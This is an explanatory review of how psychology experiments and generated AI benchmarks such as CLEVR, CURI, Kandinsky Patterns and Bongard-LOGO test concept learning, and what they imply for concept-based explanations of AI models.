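# Benchmarks for human concept learning and their use in testing concept-based explanations

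## What is a concept, and how do experiments show that someone has learned one?

Concept learning is working out, from examples, which things belong together and which do not. A child who has met a few dogs and then correctly calls an unfamiliar animal a dog has learned a concept. Psychologists have studied concept learning in the laboratory for about a century, often with made-up categories of simple shapes. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built benchmark suites for it, which are fixed sets of tasks, or programs that generate tasks, with a scoring rule for comparing learners. In *Toward human-level concept learning*, Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2023) surveyed nineteen such datasets and cited the growing interest in explainable AI as one reason they are needed.

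According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it is fairly uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about what kind of thing they are. For experiments, it is enough to define a concept as a way of grouping things that lets a learner decide whether a new case belongs. A concept's extension is the set of cases it applies to. In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho distinguish the extension from the features that people associate with a concept, because the two do not always agree. For example, people judge that whales and dolphins have many features of fish, such as swimming, living in oceans and having fins, but still classify them as mammals.

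An experimenter sees only how a person sorts things and has to infer the rule behind the sorting. Usually several rules fit. Suppose a learner is told that a small black triangle and a small black square belong to a category, and that a large white triangle and a large white square do not. The rules "black", "small", "black and small", and "black or small" all fit these four examples. New cases can distinguish between them. A learner who accepts a large black triangle must be using "black" or "black or small", and whether they also accept a small white triangle shows which.

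Learners may also have to weigh a simple rule that makes a few mistakes against a complicated one that makes none. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) introduced a set of categories that psychologists have since used in at least 30 studies. The objects have four two-valued features, and learners train on nine of the 16 possible objects, five in category A and four in category B. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, point out that a rule using only the first feature gets seven of the nine right, while a more complicated rule can get all nine. In the human data they reproduce, participants put one untrained object into category A 82% of the time and another only 20% of the time. Participants also disagreed about the trained objects, and Marinescu and colleagues suggest this is probably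 because some of those objects fit more of the candidate rules than others.

### Eight objects and six types of category

A person's answers to new cases are evidence of what they have learned, and so is how hard it was to learn. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment on this difficulty, and theories of concept learning still have to account for its results.

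The objects vary in three features with two values each: colour (black or white), shape (triangle or square) and size (small or large). This gives eight objects, and the learner has to find out which four belong to the category. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but most of them share their structure with others. For example, swapping colour for size turns "the black ones belong" into "the small ones belong". Houser (2024), in *A boundedly rational model for category learning*, explains that six structurally distinct types remain once such swaps no longer count. The table gives one example of each, using the listing in Marinescu and colleagues.

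| Object | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small black triangle | in | in | in | in | in | in |
| Large black triangle | in | in | in | in | in | out |
| Small black square | in | out | in | in | in | out |
| Large black square | in | out | out | out | out | in |
| Small white triangle | out | out | out | in | out | out |
| Large white triangle | out | out | in | out | out | in |
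| Small white square | out | in | out | out | out | in |
| Large white square | out | in | out | out | in | out |

Type I depends on one feature. The black objects belong, and shape and size make no difference.

Type II depends on two features in combination. Its members are the black triangles and the white squares, regardless of size. Logicians call this rule an exclusive-or, because an object belongs if it is black or square but not both. Colour alone does not predict membership, since half of the objects of each colour belong, and the same is true of shape.

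In Type VI all three features matter, and a learner who knows only two of them still has to guess. An object belongs if it has an even number (zero or two) of the properties "white", "square" and "large". Changing any single feature therefore changes whether the object belongs, so the objects most like a member are all non-members. A learner who does not notice this odd-or-even pattern, known as parity, has to memorise eight separate answers. Someone who counts and someone who has memorised the list end up with the same extension, and because there are no other objects to test them on, we cannot tell them apart by their final answers.

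Types III, IV and V lie in between. Each example in the table keeps three of the four black objects and swaps the large black square for a white object, and the choice of white object determines the type. Houser describes all three types as the rule "black" with two exceptions, one black object to leave out and one white object to include. Types III and IV also have shorter rules. In Type III, a learner who checks size first needs only one more feature, shape for the large objects and colour for the small ones. In Type IV, an object belongs if it shares at least two features with the small black triangle.

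People find Type I the easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V at roughly the same level, and Type VI the hardest. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) use the six types to compare neural networks with people in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, and they reproduce error rates from a laboratory repetition of the experiment. Errors on Type I fell to zero after four blocks of 16 trials. The average error was 3.2% for Type II and 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.5% for Types III, IV and V. Participants still got about 10.6% of Type VI answers wrong after 15 blocks.

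Every type involves the same eight objects and eight answers, so all six should be about equally hard if people simply memorised each object's label. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013) note in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* that psychologists often take the unequal difficulty to mean that people form a more abstract idea of the category, for instance by inferring a rule.

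Crump and colleagues also repeated the experiment online. On each trial a participant saw one object, clicked category A or category B, and then learned whether the answer was right. Participants counted as having learned the category once they completed two consecutive blocks of 16 trials without a mistake. The first attempts gave noisy results, apparently partly because some participants believed that the rule changed from block to block. Higher pay barely helped, but a short quiz on the instructions helped a good deal. With the quiz, 100% of participants reached the criterion on Type I, 73.1% on Type II, 56.4% on Type IV and 44.8% on Type VI. However, the error curves for Types II and IV were nearly the same, as some earlier laboratory studies had also found. Kurtz and colleagues have argued that the advantage of Type II depends on how strongly the instructions encourage people to look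 for a rule they can put into words. So it is well established that Type I is the easiest and Type VI the hardest, but the order of the types in between depends more on how the experimenter sets up the task.

### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists have three main accounts of what people learn when they learn a category. On the rule account, they learn something like a definition. Levering and Kurtz give the example of "grandmother": a person must be female and have grandchildren, and anyone who meets both conditions is a grandmother. Goldstone and colleagues trace the most influential version of this account to experiments that Bruner, Goodnow and Austin published in 1956. Participants chose cards to test, heard whether each card fitted a hidden rule, and formed and tested hypotheses about the rule. Later work found that "white and square" is easier to learn than "if white then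 square", which is easier than "white if and only if square". (If the only shapes are triangles and squares, the last rule is the Type II category in the table.) According to the review *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins also explained their results as people selecting hypotheses and applying rules, possibly with the help of words.

Everyday categories fit this account less well. Wittgenstein argued that no definition covers everything we call a game while leaving out wars and debates, and "unmarried man" seems wrong as a definition of "bachelor" because it includes the Pope. People are also unsure where the boundaries of these categories lie. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber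 is not, but they disagreed about items such as bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions.

The best-known evidence against the view that concepts are purely rules is the typicality effect, in which people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs. If a concept were only a definition, everything that met it should count equally. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of the effect. They took six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items in each, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Each attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and the sum of an item's attribute scores measured how much it had in common with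 the rest. These totals correlated strongly with typicality ratings that other people had given earlier. Four of the categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Some of these shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category.

A person may know a rule and still find some cases that satisfy it more natural than others, so typicality effects do not show that people have no rules. Goldstone and colleagues report that even "triangle", which has an exact definition, behaves as a graded concept. The effects do rule out the idea that a concept consists only of its definition.

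According to the prototype account, which is based on typicality, a learner summarises a category by its most common or average features and judges a new case by how close it is to that summary and how far it is from the summaries of other categories. Goldstone and colleagues describe the classic demonstration, by Posner and Keele in 1968, in which participants learned to sort patterns of nine dots made by slightly shifting the dots of a few original patterns. Participants never saw the originals during training, yet afterwards they sorted them more accurately than they sorted new distortions. Type II of the six types is a problem for this account. Half of its members are black, half are triangles and half are small, and the same is true of its non-members, so a learner who stored only the average of each group could not tell them apart. Yet people learn Type II, often faster than Type IV,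 which has a clear prototype in the small black triangle. More generally, Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020) note that people have little trouble with exclusive-or categories, which no theory that adds up the evidence from each feature separately can explain.

On the exemplar account, which Medin and Schaffer set out in 1978, the learner stores individual cases and no summary. A new object brings similar stored cases to mind, and their labels decide the answer. To measure similarity, Medin and Schaffer give each feature a number between 0 and 1 for how alike two objects are on it, and multiply the numbers together. The probability of answering "A" is then

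P(A) = (summed similarity to stored A cases) ÷ (summed similarity to all stored cases).

Because the numbers are multiplied together, one serious mismatch can outweigh many matches. For example, a mannequin resembles a person in most respects, but people don't classify it as one. The account also explains Posner and Keele's result without assuming a prototype, because the original pattern is similar to many of the stored distortions.

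Working the formula through for the six types shows what else it needs. Suppose that a mismatch on any feature multiplies similarity by 0.2 and that the learner has stored all eight objects with their labels. The average probability of a correct answer comes to 0.83 for Type I, between 0.73 and 0.79 for Types III to V, 0.72 for Type II and 0.65 for Type VI. Type II is in the wrong place. But Medin and Schaffer let attention change the numbers for individual features. A learner who realises that size is irrelevant in Type II can concentrate on colour and shape. If a mismatch on either of those now multiplies similarity by 0.1, the probability rises to 0.83, and Type II moves ahead of Types III to V. (Type I gains in the same way and stays in front.)

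If that is the right explanation, Type II should lose its advantage when people cannot attend to the features one at a time. Brightness and saturation, for instance, tend to blend into a single impression of a colour. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 participants on the six types using features that blend like this. Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V, as exemplar models had predicted. The order of difficulty for humans therefore depends partly on how they perceive the materials.

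The debate among the three accounts is unresolved. Goldstone and colleagues observe that evidence for rules tends to come from categories that experimenters built from simple rules, evidence for prototypes from distortions of a single pattern, and evidence for exemplars from categories with exceptions that people have to memorise. They think people have several strategies and choose among them according to the category. People may also differ from one another. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues collected similarity and feature judgements to estimate how many variants of the same common concept people hold. Any test of whether a concept is "the human one" therefore has to specify which people and which materials it covers.

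A concept-based explanation describes an AI model's output or inner workings in terms that the explainer expects people to understand, such as "striped" or "inside". The explainer is claiming that the model uses the concept, and that people mean the same concept when they use the word. Could tests of concept learning show that the second claim is true?

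## How are benchmarks built from rule-generated scenes?

A test of concept learning needs a correct answer for every case. If the cases are photographs, people have to supply the answers, and people disagree, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did about whether bookends are furniture. Many benchmark designers avoid this problem by writing a program that places simple objects in a scene, which gives them a complete record of what the scene contains. A second program uses that record to determine whether a rule holds, or what the answer to a question is. The designers then divide the material into training and test sets, often so that the test set contains combinations that never occur in training.

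The best-known benchmark of this kind is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a set of computer-drawn pictures with questions about them. Its name recalls Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. The researchers wanted to find out whether models that answer questions about pictures were relying on similar cues.

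### From a list of objects to a question and its answer

A CLEVR scene starts as a list of three to ten objects. A program randomly picks each object's shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (large or small), material (shiny metal or matte rubber), colour (one of eight) and position. The list also records which objects are left of, right of, behind or in front of which others. Rendering software then turns the list into a picture.

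The questions start as programs too. The program for "How many red things are there?" takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. In a scene with a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cube, from left to right, another question might be "What colour is the cube to the left of the sphere?" Its program finds the sphere, collects everything to the left of it, keeps the cubes and reads off the colour, which is red. The model under test gets only the picture and the English question.

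Johnson and colleagues made their generator discard questions that were ambiguous or included unnecessary detail. A question about "the cube to the left of the sphere" has no single answer if two cubes are there, and the words "to the left of the sphere" are unnecessary if the scene has only one cube. The researchers used 90 templates, each with about four wordings, to produce 999,968 questions about 100,000 images. Of these questions, 853,554 are distinct. The training set has 70,000 of the images, and the validation and test sets have 15,000 each.

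They also balanced the answers so that a model could not do well by always giving the most common one. To check this, they trained a network on the questions without the pictures. It did no better than chance at naming colours (about 12.5%), but it reached 60% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present and 42% on counting. This is probably because a long description such as "large red cube" fits fewer objects than a short one, so the length of a question hints at its answer.

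A model can also use the picture but ignore part of the question. If both cubes in the example were red, a model that ignored "to the left of the sphere" would still be right. A model can often find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" by looking in the lower half of the image. When Johnson and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer with this kind of shortcut, their best network became significantly worse at reporting the properties of objects. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial words mean. Their finding was about networks from 2016, but in general, a correct answer is evidence for a concept only if the solver could not easily have reached it without the concept.

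Even a perfect score would not show that a model had learned the concept people use. Johnson and colleagues found that the everyday meaning of words like "behind" depends on viewpoint and context in ways that were hard to program. They therefore used a geometrical definition, in which one object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. This gives every question a definite answer under the designers' definition, but people might not say "behind" in the same cases.

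### Splits that hold back combinations

If the training and test scenes come from the same generator with the same settings, a model may do well by memorising which properties tend to occur together. A compositional split prevents this by testing the model on new combinations of parts and properties that appeared separately in training. The ability to handle such combinations is called compositional generalisation.

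Johnson and colleagues made such a split, CLEVR-CoGenT, with colours and shapes. In the training images, all cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. In the test images, the two shapes swapped colours. Spheres could be any of the eight colours in both sets, so the network had seen every colour and every shape but not every pairing. The best network's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres barely changed. It had apparently learned to use shape as a clue to colour. Its accuracy on whether cubes and cylinders were metal or rubber fell less, from 90% to 81%. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, still describes the split as a check on whether models generalise systematically.

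By the end of the decade, several models were scoring 97% to 99% on the ordinary CLEVR test. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, asked whether these models could handle new questions about the same kind of picture. CLEVR questions can pick out an object by its position ("left of the cube") or by a property it shares with another object ("the same size as the cube"). They can also ask for a comparison, such as whether two things have the same colour. But no comparison question in CLEVR uses "the same size as" to pick out one of the things to compare. CLOSURE consists of seven tests that fill gaps like this one, using only words and operations that CLEVR already contains. Each test has 3,600 questions for validation and another 3,600 for the final test, so each of the two sets holds 25,200 questions. (The 2023 review by Holzinger and colleagues lists CLOSURE as the same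 size as CLEVR, which has about 150,000 in each.)

One model, NS-VQA, translates the question into a program and runs it on the list of objects it has recognised. Its reported accuracy on CLEVR was 99.8%. It stayed above 95% on four of the CLOSURE tests, but averaged 70%, 50% and 33% on the three that join descriptions with "and" or "or". Bahdanau and colleagues also tested neural module networks, which have a separate component for each operation and connect the components differently for each question. Even when the researchers supplied the correct program, an established version of these networks did worse on six of the seven tests than on comparable CLEVR questions, and it scored 45% on one of the "or" tests. The component named "same size" had not learned an operation that worked wherever the program put it, so neither its name nor a diagram of the network reliably showed what it computed.

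After training on 36 examples from each test, the models that use programs did as well on six of the seven tests as on similar CLEVR questions. On the remaining test, NS-VQA still averaged only 51% unless the researchers also gave it the correct programs for the new examples. This suggests that the original failures came partly from a narrow range of training questions, and that the models could learn most of the missing combinations from a few examples.

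A model that passes one compositional split may fail another. In an earlier dataset, SQOOP, models must judge whether one object stands in a given spatial relation to another, and most pairs of objects are held back during training. (The 2023 review calls the dataset "SCOOP" and expands the name incorrectly.) The same type of module network that did badly on CLOSURE had generalised perfectly on SQOOP when its components were arranged in a tree. Bahdanau and colleagues could not explain the difference. It is therefore safer to name the combinations a model can handle than to say it generalises compositionally.

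### Collisions and their causes

CLEVR's scenes are still images, but some concepts apply only to events. For *CLEVRER*, Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) used a physics simulator to make 20,000 five-second videos of objects like CLEVR's sliding and colliding on a table. Half the videos are for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. No two objects in a video share the same colour, material and shape, so these three attributes together always identify a single object.

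The videos come with about 305,000 questions of four types. Descriptive questions, roughly 72% of the total, ask what happens in the video. Explanatory questions ask what was responsible for an event. Predictive questions ask what will happen after the video stops, and their answers come from two more seconds of simulation that the model does not receive. Counterfactual questions ask what would happen if a condition were changed, for instance if one of the objects were removed.

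CLEVRER needed a definition of "responsible for" that a computer could apply. Under its rule, one event causes another if it happened to the same object immediately before, and responsibility passes along the chain. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the first collision is responsible for the second, and so is the cube. The rule doesn't take into account whether the sphere would have hit the cylinder anyway, so CLEVRER can count the cube as responsible for a collision that, according to its own simulator, would have happened without the cube.

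People may well judge such cases differently. Holzinger and colleagues describe a successor, CLEVRER-Humans, that replaces the rule with people's judgements. Participants rate how far one event caused another on a scale from 1 to 5. The two datasets use similar videos and the same word, "cause", but CLEVRER-Humans tests agreement with people rather than with a rule.

Of the first models that Yi and colleagues tried, the one most accurate on descriptive questions got 86% of them right. It answered 43% of predictive questions, 25% of counterfactual ones and 22% of explanatory ones completely correctly, where random guessing would give about 26%, 10% and 8%. These scores are out of date, but the gap shows why the designers separated the question types. Most of the questions were descriptive, so an overall average would have hidden the model's weakness on the other types.

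### Kandinsky Patterns

In CLEVR and its successors, the model receives a question that already names the concepts it needs. In Kandinsky Patterns, the learner has to find the rule. Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller say the idea came from watching pathologists, who interpret shapes, colours and arrangements in tissue and then write down their explanation as a diagnosis. The patterns are named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky and use much simpler shapes.

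Müller and Holzinger (2019), in *Kandinsky Patterns*, build them from three definitions. A Kandinsky Figure is a square image containing one or more geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. The objects must not overlap, and a person must be able to tell them apart easily. A statement is a sentence or mathematical function that is either true or false of each figure. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which the statement is true. In the terms of the previous section, the pattern is the statement's extension. (The 2023 review also calls the set of figures for which the statement is false a pattern, which departs from the original definition.)

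For example, every figure might have exactly four objects, each a circle, square or triangle in red, blue or yellow. For the statement "all elements are red", the function returns 1 if all four objects are red and 0 otherwise. The figures that get a 1 form the pattern, whatever the shapes, sizes and positions of their objects.

To turn this into a good test, the designer has to deliberately include all-red figures, as well as near misses in which a single element is blue or yellow. If the program picks each colour at random, only one figure in 81 will be entirely red, and a learner who always answers "no" will be right almost 99% of the time. A learner who wrongly concludes that "at least three elements are red" will be right about 90% of the time, because only eight figures in 81 have exactly three red elements.

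Müller and Holzinger use near misses to describe how a hypothesis can be wrong. In their example, the true statement is that a figure contains two pairs of objects with matching shapes, and that the colours match in one pair and differ in the other. The hypothesis "two pairs with matching shapes" is too broad because it includes figures with the wrong colours. "Two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is too narrow because the shapes could also be squares. Müller and Holzinger call the figures on which the hypothesis and the true statement disagree counterfactuals, and these show what needs correcting.

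By their definition, two statements are equivalent if they pick out the same figures. This lets researchers compare a person's sentence with a computer's function, but it also hides some differences. If the only colours are red, blue and yellow, "all elements are red" is equivalent to "no element is blue or yellow", but a figure with a green element could satisfy only the second statement. A learner can therefore match the intended rule on every figure the generator can produce and still have a different concept.

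The rules can be much harder than this one. Müller and Holzinger list possible ingredients ranging from number and position to Gestalt principles, by which people see separate objects as a group or a larger shape. One of their challenges uses only blue and yellow circles of equal size. They ask for a network that can classify the figures and for an explanation in ordinary language, which they say is the main aim. Other researchers have since adapted the figures. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses a version in which models can give correct answers using concepts that don't have their intended meanings.

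Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller (2019), in *KANDINSKY Patterns as IQ-Test for Machine Learning*, collected explanations of such images from 271 people in an online study. Most explanations referred to the shape, colour and size of individual objects and to the number of objects. Comparisons such as "more" or "smaller" were significantly less common, and people almost never mentioned location.

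The study presents these results as preliminary, and what people mention must depend partly on which images they see. People may also rely on things they do not put into words. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the concepts a designer lists are the ones people would think of first. Position is one of the four basic properties of every Kandinsky object, and many CLEVR questions depend on it.

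In *KANDINSKYPatterns*, Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller (2021) wrote that Kandinsky Patterns still needed dedicated splits to test generalisation, and measurements of how well people describe the patterns and tell them apart. At that point, Kandinsky Patterns had a generator with exact definitions and some example challenges, but no fixed test with a human score to compare against.

### CURI and deliberate ambiguity

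A few examples usually fit more than one rule. Most designers try to remove this ambiguity, but *CURI* (Compositional Reasoning Under Uncertainty), by Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020), made it part of the test. The learner sees a handful of scenes that fit a concept and some that do not, then classifies new scenes. Bongard-LOGO, also from 2020, has a similar format.

The concepts come from a grammar, a set of building blocks with rules for combining them. The blocks include properties such as colour and location, comparisons such as "equal to" and "greater than", the words "and", "or" and "not", counting, and the expressions "for all" and "there exists". For example, "there is a blue object and all the others are cubes" combines a statement about one object's colour with one about the shapes of the rest. The grammar can produce an unlimited number of concepts, and Vedantam and colleagues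 sampled and filtered them to get 14,929. Findings about people influenced the choice of concepts. For example, the grammar produces "or" less often because people find concepts that use it hard to learn.

In each episode, the learner studies five scenes that fit the concept and 20 that do not, and then classifies another 25 in the same proportions. The scenes that do not fit may be random, or they may be hard negatives, which fit a different concept that is also true of all five positive examples. Each version of the benchmark has 500,000 episodes for training, 5,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. The scenes come as images, as sounds or as written lists of objects and properties.

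The versions differ in what they leave out of the training concepts. In one, no training concept mentions both "red" and "rubber". In another, the training concepts have at most ten symbols and the test concepts are longer. A third leaves out a whole property value. Yellow objects appear in the training scenes, but no training concept refers to yellow.

With so much ambiguity, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be wrong, so Vedantam and colleagues compare models with an ideal Bayesian learner rather than with a score of 100%. The learner is a calculation that gives every concept a starting probability (its prior), updates the probabilities using the examples, and classifies a new scene by adding up the probabilities of all the concepts it fits.

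A small case shows how this works. Suppose there are 100 possible scenes. "All objects are red" fits 10 of them, and "some object is red" fits 50, including those 10. The learner considers these two concepts equally likely beforehand. It then sees three examples, drawn at random from the scenes that fit the true concept, and all three contain only red objects. If the narrow concept is the true one, each of these scenes had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up. If the broad one is true, the chance was 1 in 50. (The same scene can come up twice.) The ratio of the two probabilities is

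(1/10)³ ÷ (1/50)³ = 5³ = 125,

so the odds are 125 to 1 in favour of "all objects are red". Asked about a new scene with one red and two blue objects, the learner gives it a probability of 1 in 126 of belonging, because only the broad concept accepts it.

Both concepts fit the three examples, but the narrow one is more likely because, if the broad one were true, three random examples would probably have included an object of another colour. This argument fails if someone picked the three scenes first and labelled them afterwards, because both concepts would then predict the label "yes" with certainty and the odds would stay even.

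CURI draws its positive examples at random from the scenes that fit, but the formula in the paper takes the scenes as given and scores only the labels, so the negative examples have to distinguish the two concepts. A single scene with a red and a blue object, labelled "no", rules out "some object is red". CURI remains ambiguous because thousands of other concepts are also possible.

To measure how demanding a split is, Vedantam and colleagues calculate the scores of two ideal learners. The strong learner can consider all the training and test concepts, while the weak learner can consider only the training concepts. The difference between their scores is the compositionality gap. If the gap is large, a learner can do well only by constructing concepts it never met in training. The gap was largest for the splits that hold back a colour or a shape, and zero where the training and test concepts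 were the same. On one measure, it was also 5.5 percentage points smaller on average with random negative examples than with hard ones.

The best networks of 2020 generally scored between the two ideal learners, but much closer to the weak one than a good compositional learner should. On concepts with new combinations of counts and properties, they did worse than the weak learner. They also fell short when the test concepts were the same as the training concepts, so composition was not their only difficulty. They also had trouble interpreting images. On new combinations of properties such as colour and material, one simple design averaged 53% with written lists of objects but 34% with images, on a score for how well it ranked scenes that fit the concept above those that didn't.

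A mathematically ideal learner is a useful reference, but it is not a model of a person. People, for instance, kept making mistakes on Type VI long after they had seen every object and its label. A model could therefore become less like people as it approaches CURI's ideal.

### Eight design directions

In their 2023 review, Holzinger and colleagues list eight issues that designers of such benchmarks should consider. The table phrases each issue as a question and adds an example.

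| Design direction | What the designer has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept distribution | How often should each concept appear? | Super-CLEVR, a later relative of CLEVR, varies this from equal shares to a few common concepts and many rare ones |
| Generalisation | What should be new in the test? | CLOSURE's new sentence patterns |
| Complexity | How many objects, relations and reasoning steps should a case involve? | QLEVR, another relative, combines several expressions like "all" and "some" in one question |
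| Bias | Which accidental regularities should go? | CLEVR's balanced answers |
| Ground truth conformity | Must the solver reach the answer in the intended way? | Checking whether a model attends to the relevant objects |
| Ambiguity | May one scene fit several concepts? | CURI's episodes |
| Causality | Should the test ask about causes and hypothetical changes? | CLEVRER's counterfactual questions |
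| Domain transfer | Where should the skill be useful outside the benchmark? | Kandinsky Patterns and pathology |

These decisions affect one another. Making some concepts rare in training also makes the test harder in the way a compositional split does, so a drop in accuracy could have either cause. Super-CLEVR deals with this by changing one factor at a time. It varies the visual complexity, the redundant information in the questions, the concept distribution and the combinations of properties, and reports the percentage of accuracy that a model loses for each. Holzinger and colleagues report that Keysers and colleagues recommend isolating composition by using training and test sets that contain the same basic elements in similar proportions but combine them as differently as possible. On splits of this kind, models with very high overall accuracy sometimes fell to 20%.

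According to the review, early designers tried hard to remove bias, whereas later ones accept some of it because real data are biased too. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Realistic biases belong in a test meant to predict how well a model will work on ordinary photographs. But if the test is meant to show whether the model has a particular concept, any bias that lets it succeed without the concept weakens the evidence.

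Ground truth conformity matters most for explanations. Every CLEVR question has a program that lists the steps to the answer, but the review notes that module networks sometimes gave the expected answer without following those steps. Holzinger and colleagues think designers should use methods from explainable AI to help decide in advance how far this is acceptable. CLEVR-XAI, one dataset they cover, marks the objects each question depends on so that researchers can check explanations against them. An unintended route can still be correct. The example with the red cubes has a shorter correct route than the official one, and a faithful explanation would have to report the shorter route if the model used it.

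Transfer to other domains is hard to demonstrate. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-written program could do well on CLEVR and be useless elsewhere. Holzinger and colleagues mention that researchers tried NS-VQA on scenes from the video game Minecraft, which is some evidence of transfer, though Minecraft is also a world of simple, computer-drawn objects. Their review also makes broader claims about what AI cannot do, for example that it is limited to specific tasks while people reason in an unlimited space of concepts. These claims reflect opinion in 2023 and are not a guide to current models.

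None of the eight directions covers whether people would group the scenes as the generator does. A designer could address all of them and still produce a benchmark in which "behind" or "responsible for" doesn't have its ordinary meaning. Someone has to give people the same scenes to find out.

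## How do benchmarks test a new concept from a few examples?

Over fifty years ago, the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard made a hundred visual puzzles by hand to show how far machines were from human perception. Each Bongard problem has six small black-and-white drawings on the left and six on the right. The drawings on the left share a property that none of those on the right has, and the solver has to put the difference into words. In problem 6, for instance, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. In problem 16, the spirals on the two sides turn in opposite directions.

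The solver needs both sides. Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bongard-LOGO* that an equilateral triangle could be an example of "equilateral triangle" or of "convex shape". Only the other drawings can show which concept is relevant. Bongard chose his drawings to get an idea across, so a solver can reason about his choices. If he drew large and small triangles, he presumably didn't mean size to matter. In CURI, a program picks the examples at random, so there are no intentions to reason about.

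More than one rule can fit even a carefully chosen set of drawings. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) had two people judge the rules that AI models proposed. For problem 28, both judges accepted one model's rule, "has more filled circles than unfilled circles", and another model's rule that the hollow circles do not outnumber the solid ones. Both models solved the problem, but they stated different concepts, since a new drawing with two solid and two hollow circles would satisfy only the second rule.

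Early programs had trouble even finding a rule. In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) note that one such program, RF4, could solve 41 of the hundred problems only because its makers had translated the drawings into logical formulas by hand. The makers had therefore already chosen which features of each drawing to describe, which is a large part of the puzzle for a person.

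### Twelve thousand generated problems

A hundred puzzles are too few to train a neural network on, so Nie and colleagues wrote a generator that made 12,000. Each drawing comes from a short program in the style of LOGO, a computer language whose commands move a pen across the page. A command draws a line or an arc with a given length, angle and style, which can be plain, zigzag, or a chain of small triangles, circles or squares.

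There are three types of problems. In the 3,600 free-form problems, the concept is a particular sequence of strokes, and some negative drawings differ from the positive ones in a single stroke, such as a zigzag instead of a straight line. In the 4,000 basic-shape problems, the concept is one or two of 627 human-designed shape categories, such as a fan shape with a trapezium. In the remaining 4,400 problems, the concept is one or more of 25 abstract attributes, such as "convex" and "symmetric".

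Whether a zigzag matters depends on the type of problem. It can be the only difference between two free-form shapes, but a trapezium made of zigzags or little circles still counts as a trapezium. Nie and colleagues consider this flexibility typical of human perception. They also include problems that require reading the same drawing in two ways. For "four straight lines", a line that crosses another still counts as one line, while for "six straight lines" the crossing divides it into separate lines.

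In Bongard's original problems, the solver had to state the rule that separates two sets of drawings. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver only decides whether a new drawing belongs with the positive or the negative examples, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. These answers are much easier to score, but a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used.

Nie and colleagues used 9,300 problems for training, 900 for validation and 1,800 for testing. They divided the test set into four parts, each with a different kind of novelty. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the model figure for each part comes from whichever of eight models did best on it. People took the last two parts as one test.

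| Test set | Problems | What is new | Best model, 2020 | Amateurs | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form shapes | 600 | Programs one stroke longer than any in training | 66.3 | 88.0 | 92.1 |
| Basic shapes | 480 | New pairs of shapes | 73.3 | 90.0 | 99.3 |
| Combined attributes | 400 | New pairs of familiar attributes | 63.9 | 71.0 (both parts) | 90.7 (both parts) |
| New attribute | 320 | "Has eight straight lines" | 65.4 | 71.0 (both parts) | 90.7 (both parts) |

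The human scores come from only twelve people, who each tried 20 problems from each test. The six "experts" were simply those who read the instructions carefully, with no special training, and the six "amateurs" skimmed or ignored them. On the abstract problems, the experts beat the amateurs by about 20 percentage points, while the amateurs beat the best model by less than six. Crump and colleagues' quiz had a similar effect on the six types of category. A benchmark's "human score" can therefore depend a good deal on how well the participants understood the task.

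All eight models had trained on thousands of Bongard-LOGO problems, and six used methods designed for learning from few examples. One of the other two reached 79% on the training problems but only about 50% on new free-form and basic shapes, so it had learned almost nothing that carried over. These results are dated, because current models are much larger and have trained on far more than drawings of this kind.

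### From drawings to photographs

Later researchers replaced the drawings with photographs. Bongard-HOI has about 53,000 problems about people interacting with objects, such as telling "a person driving a car" from other scenes. Bongard-OpenWorld has 1,010 problems with concepts such as "the top of a snow-covered mountain". A system that is good at naming what is in a photograph has an advantage on both benchmarks, because its training may already have taught it the concept. If so, the problem mainly tests whether it can identify a familiar concept from a few pictures.

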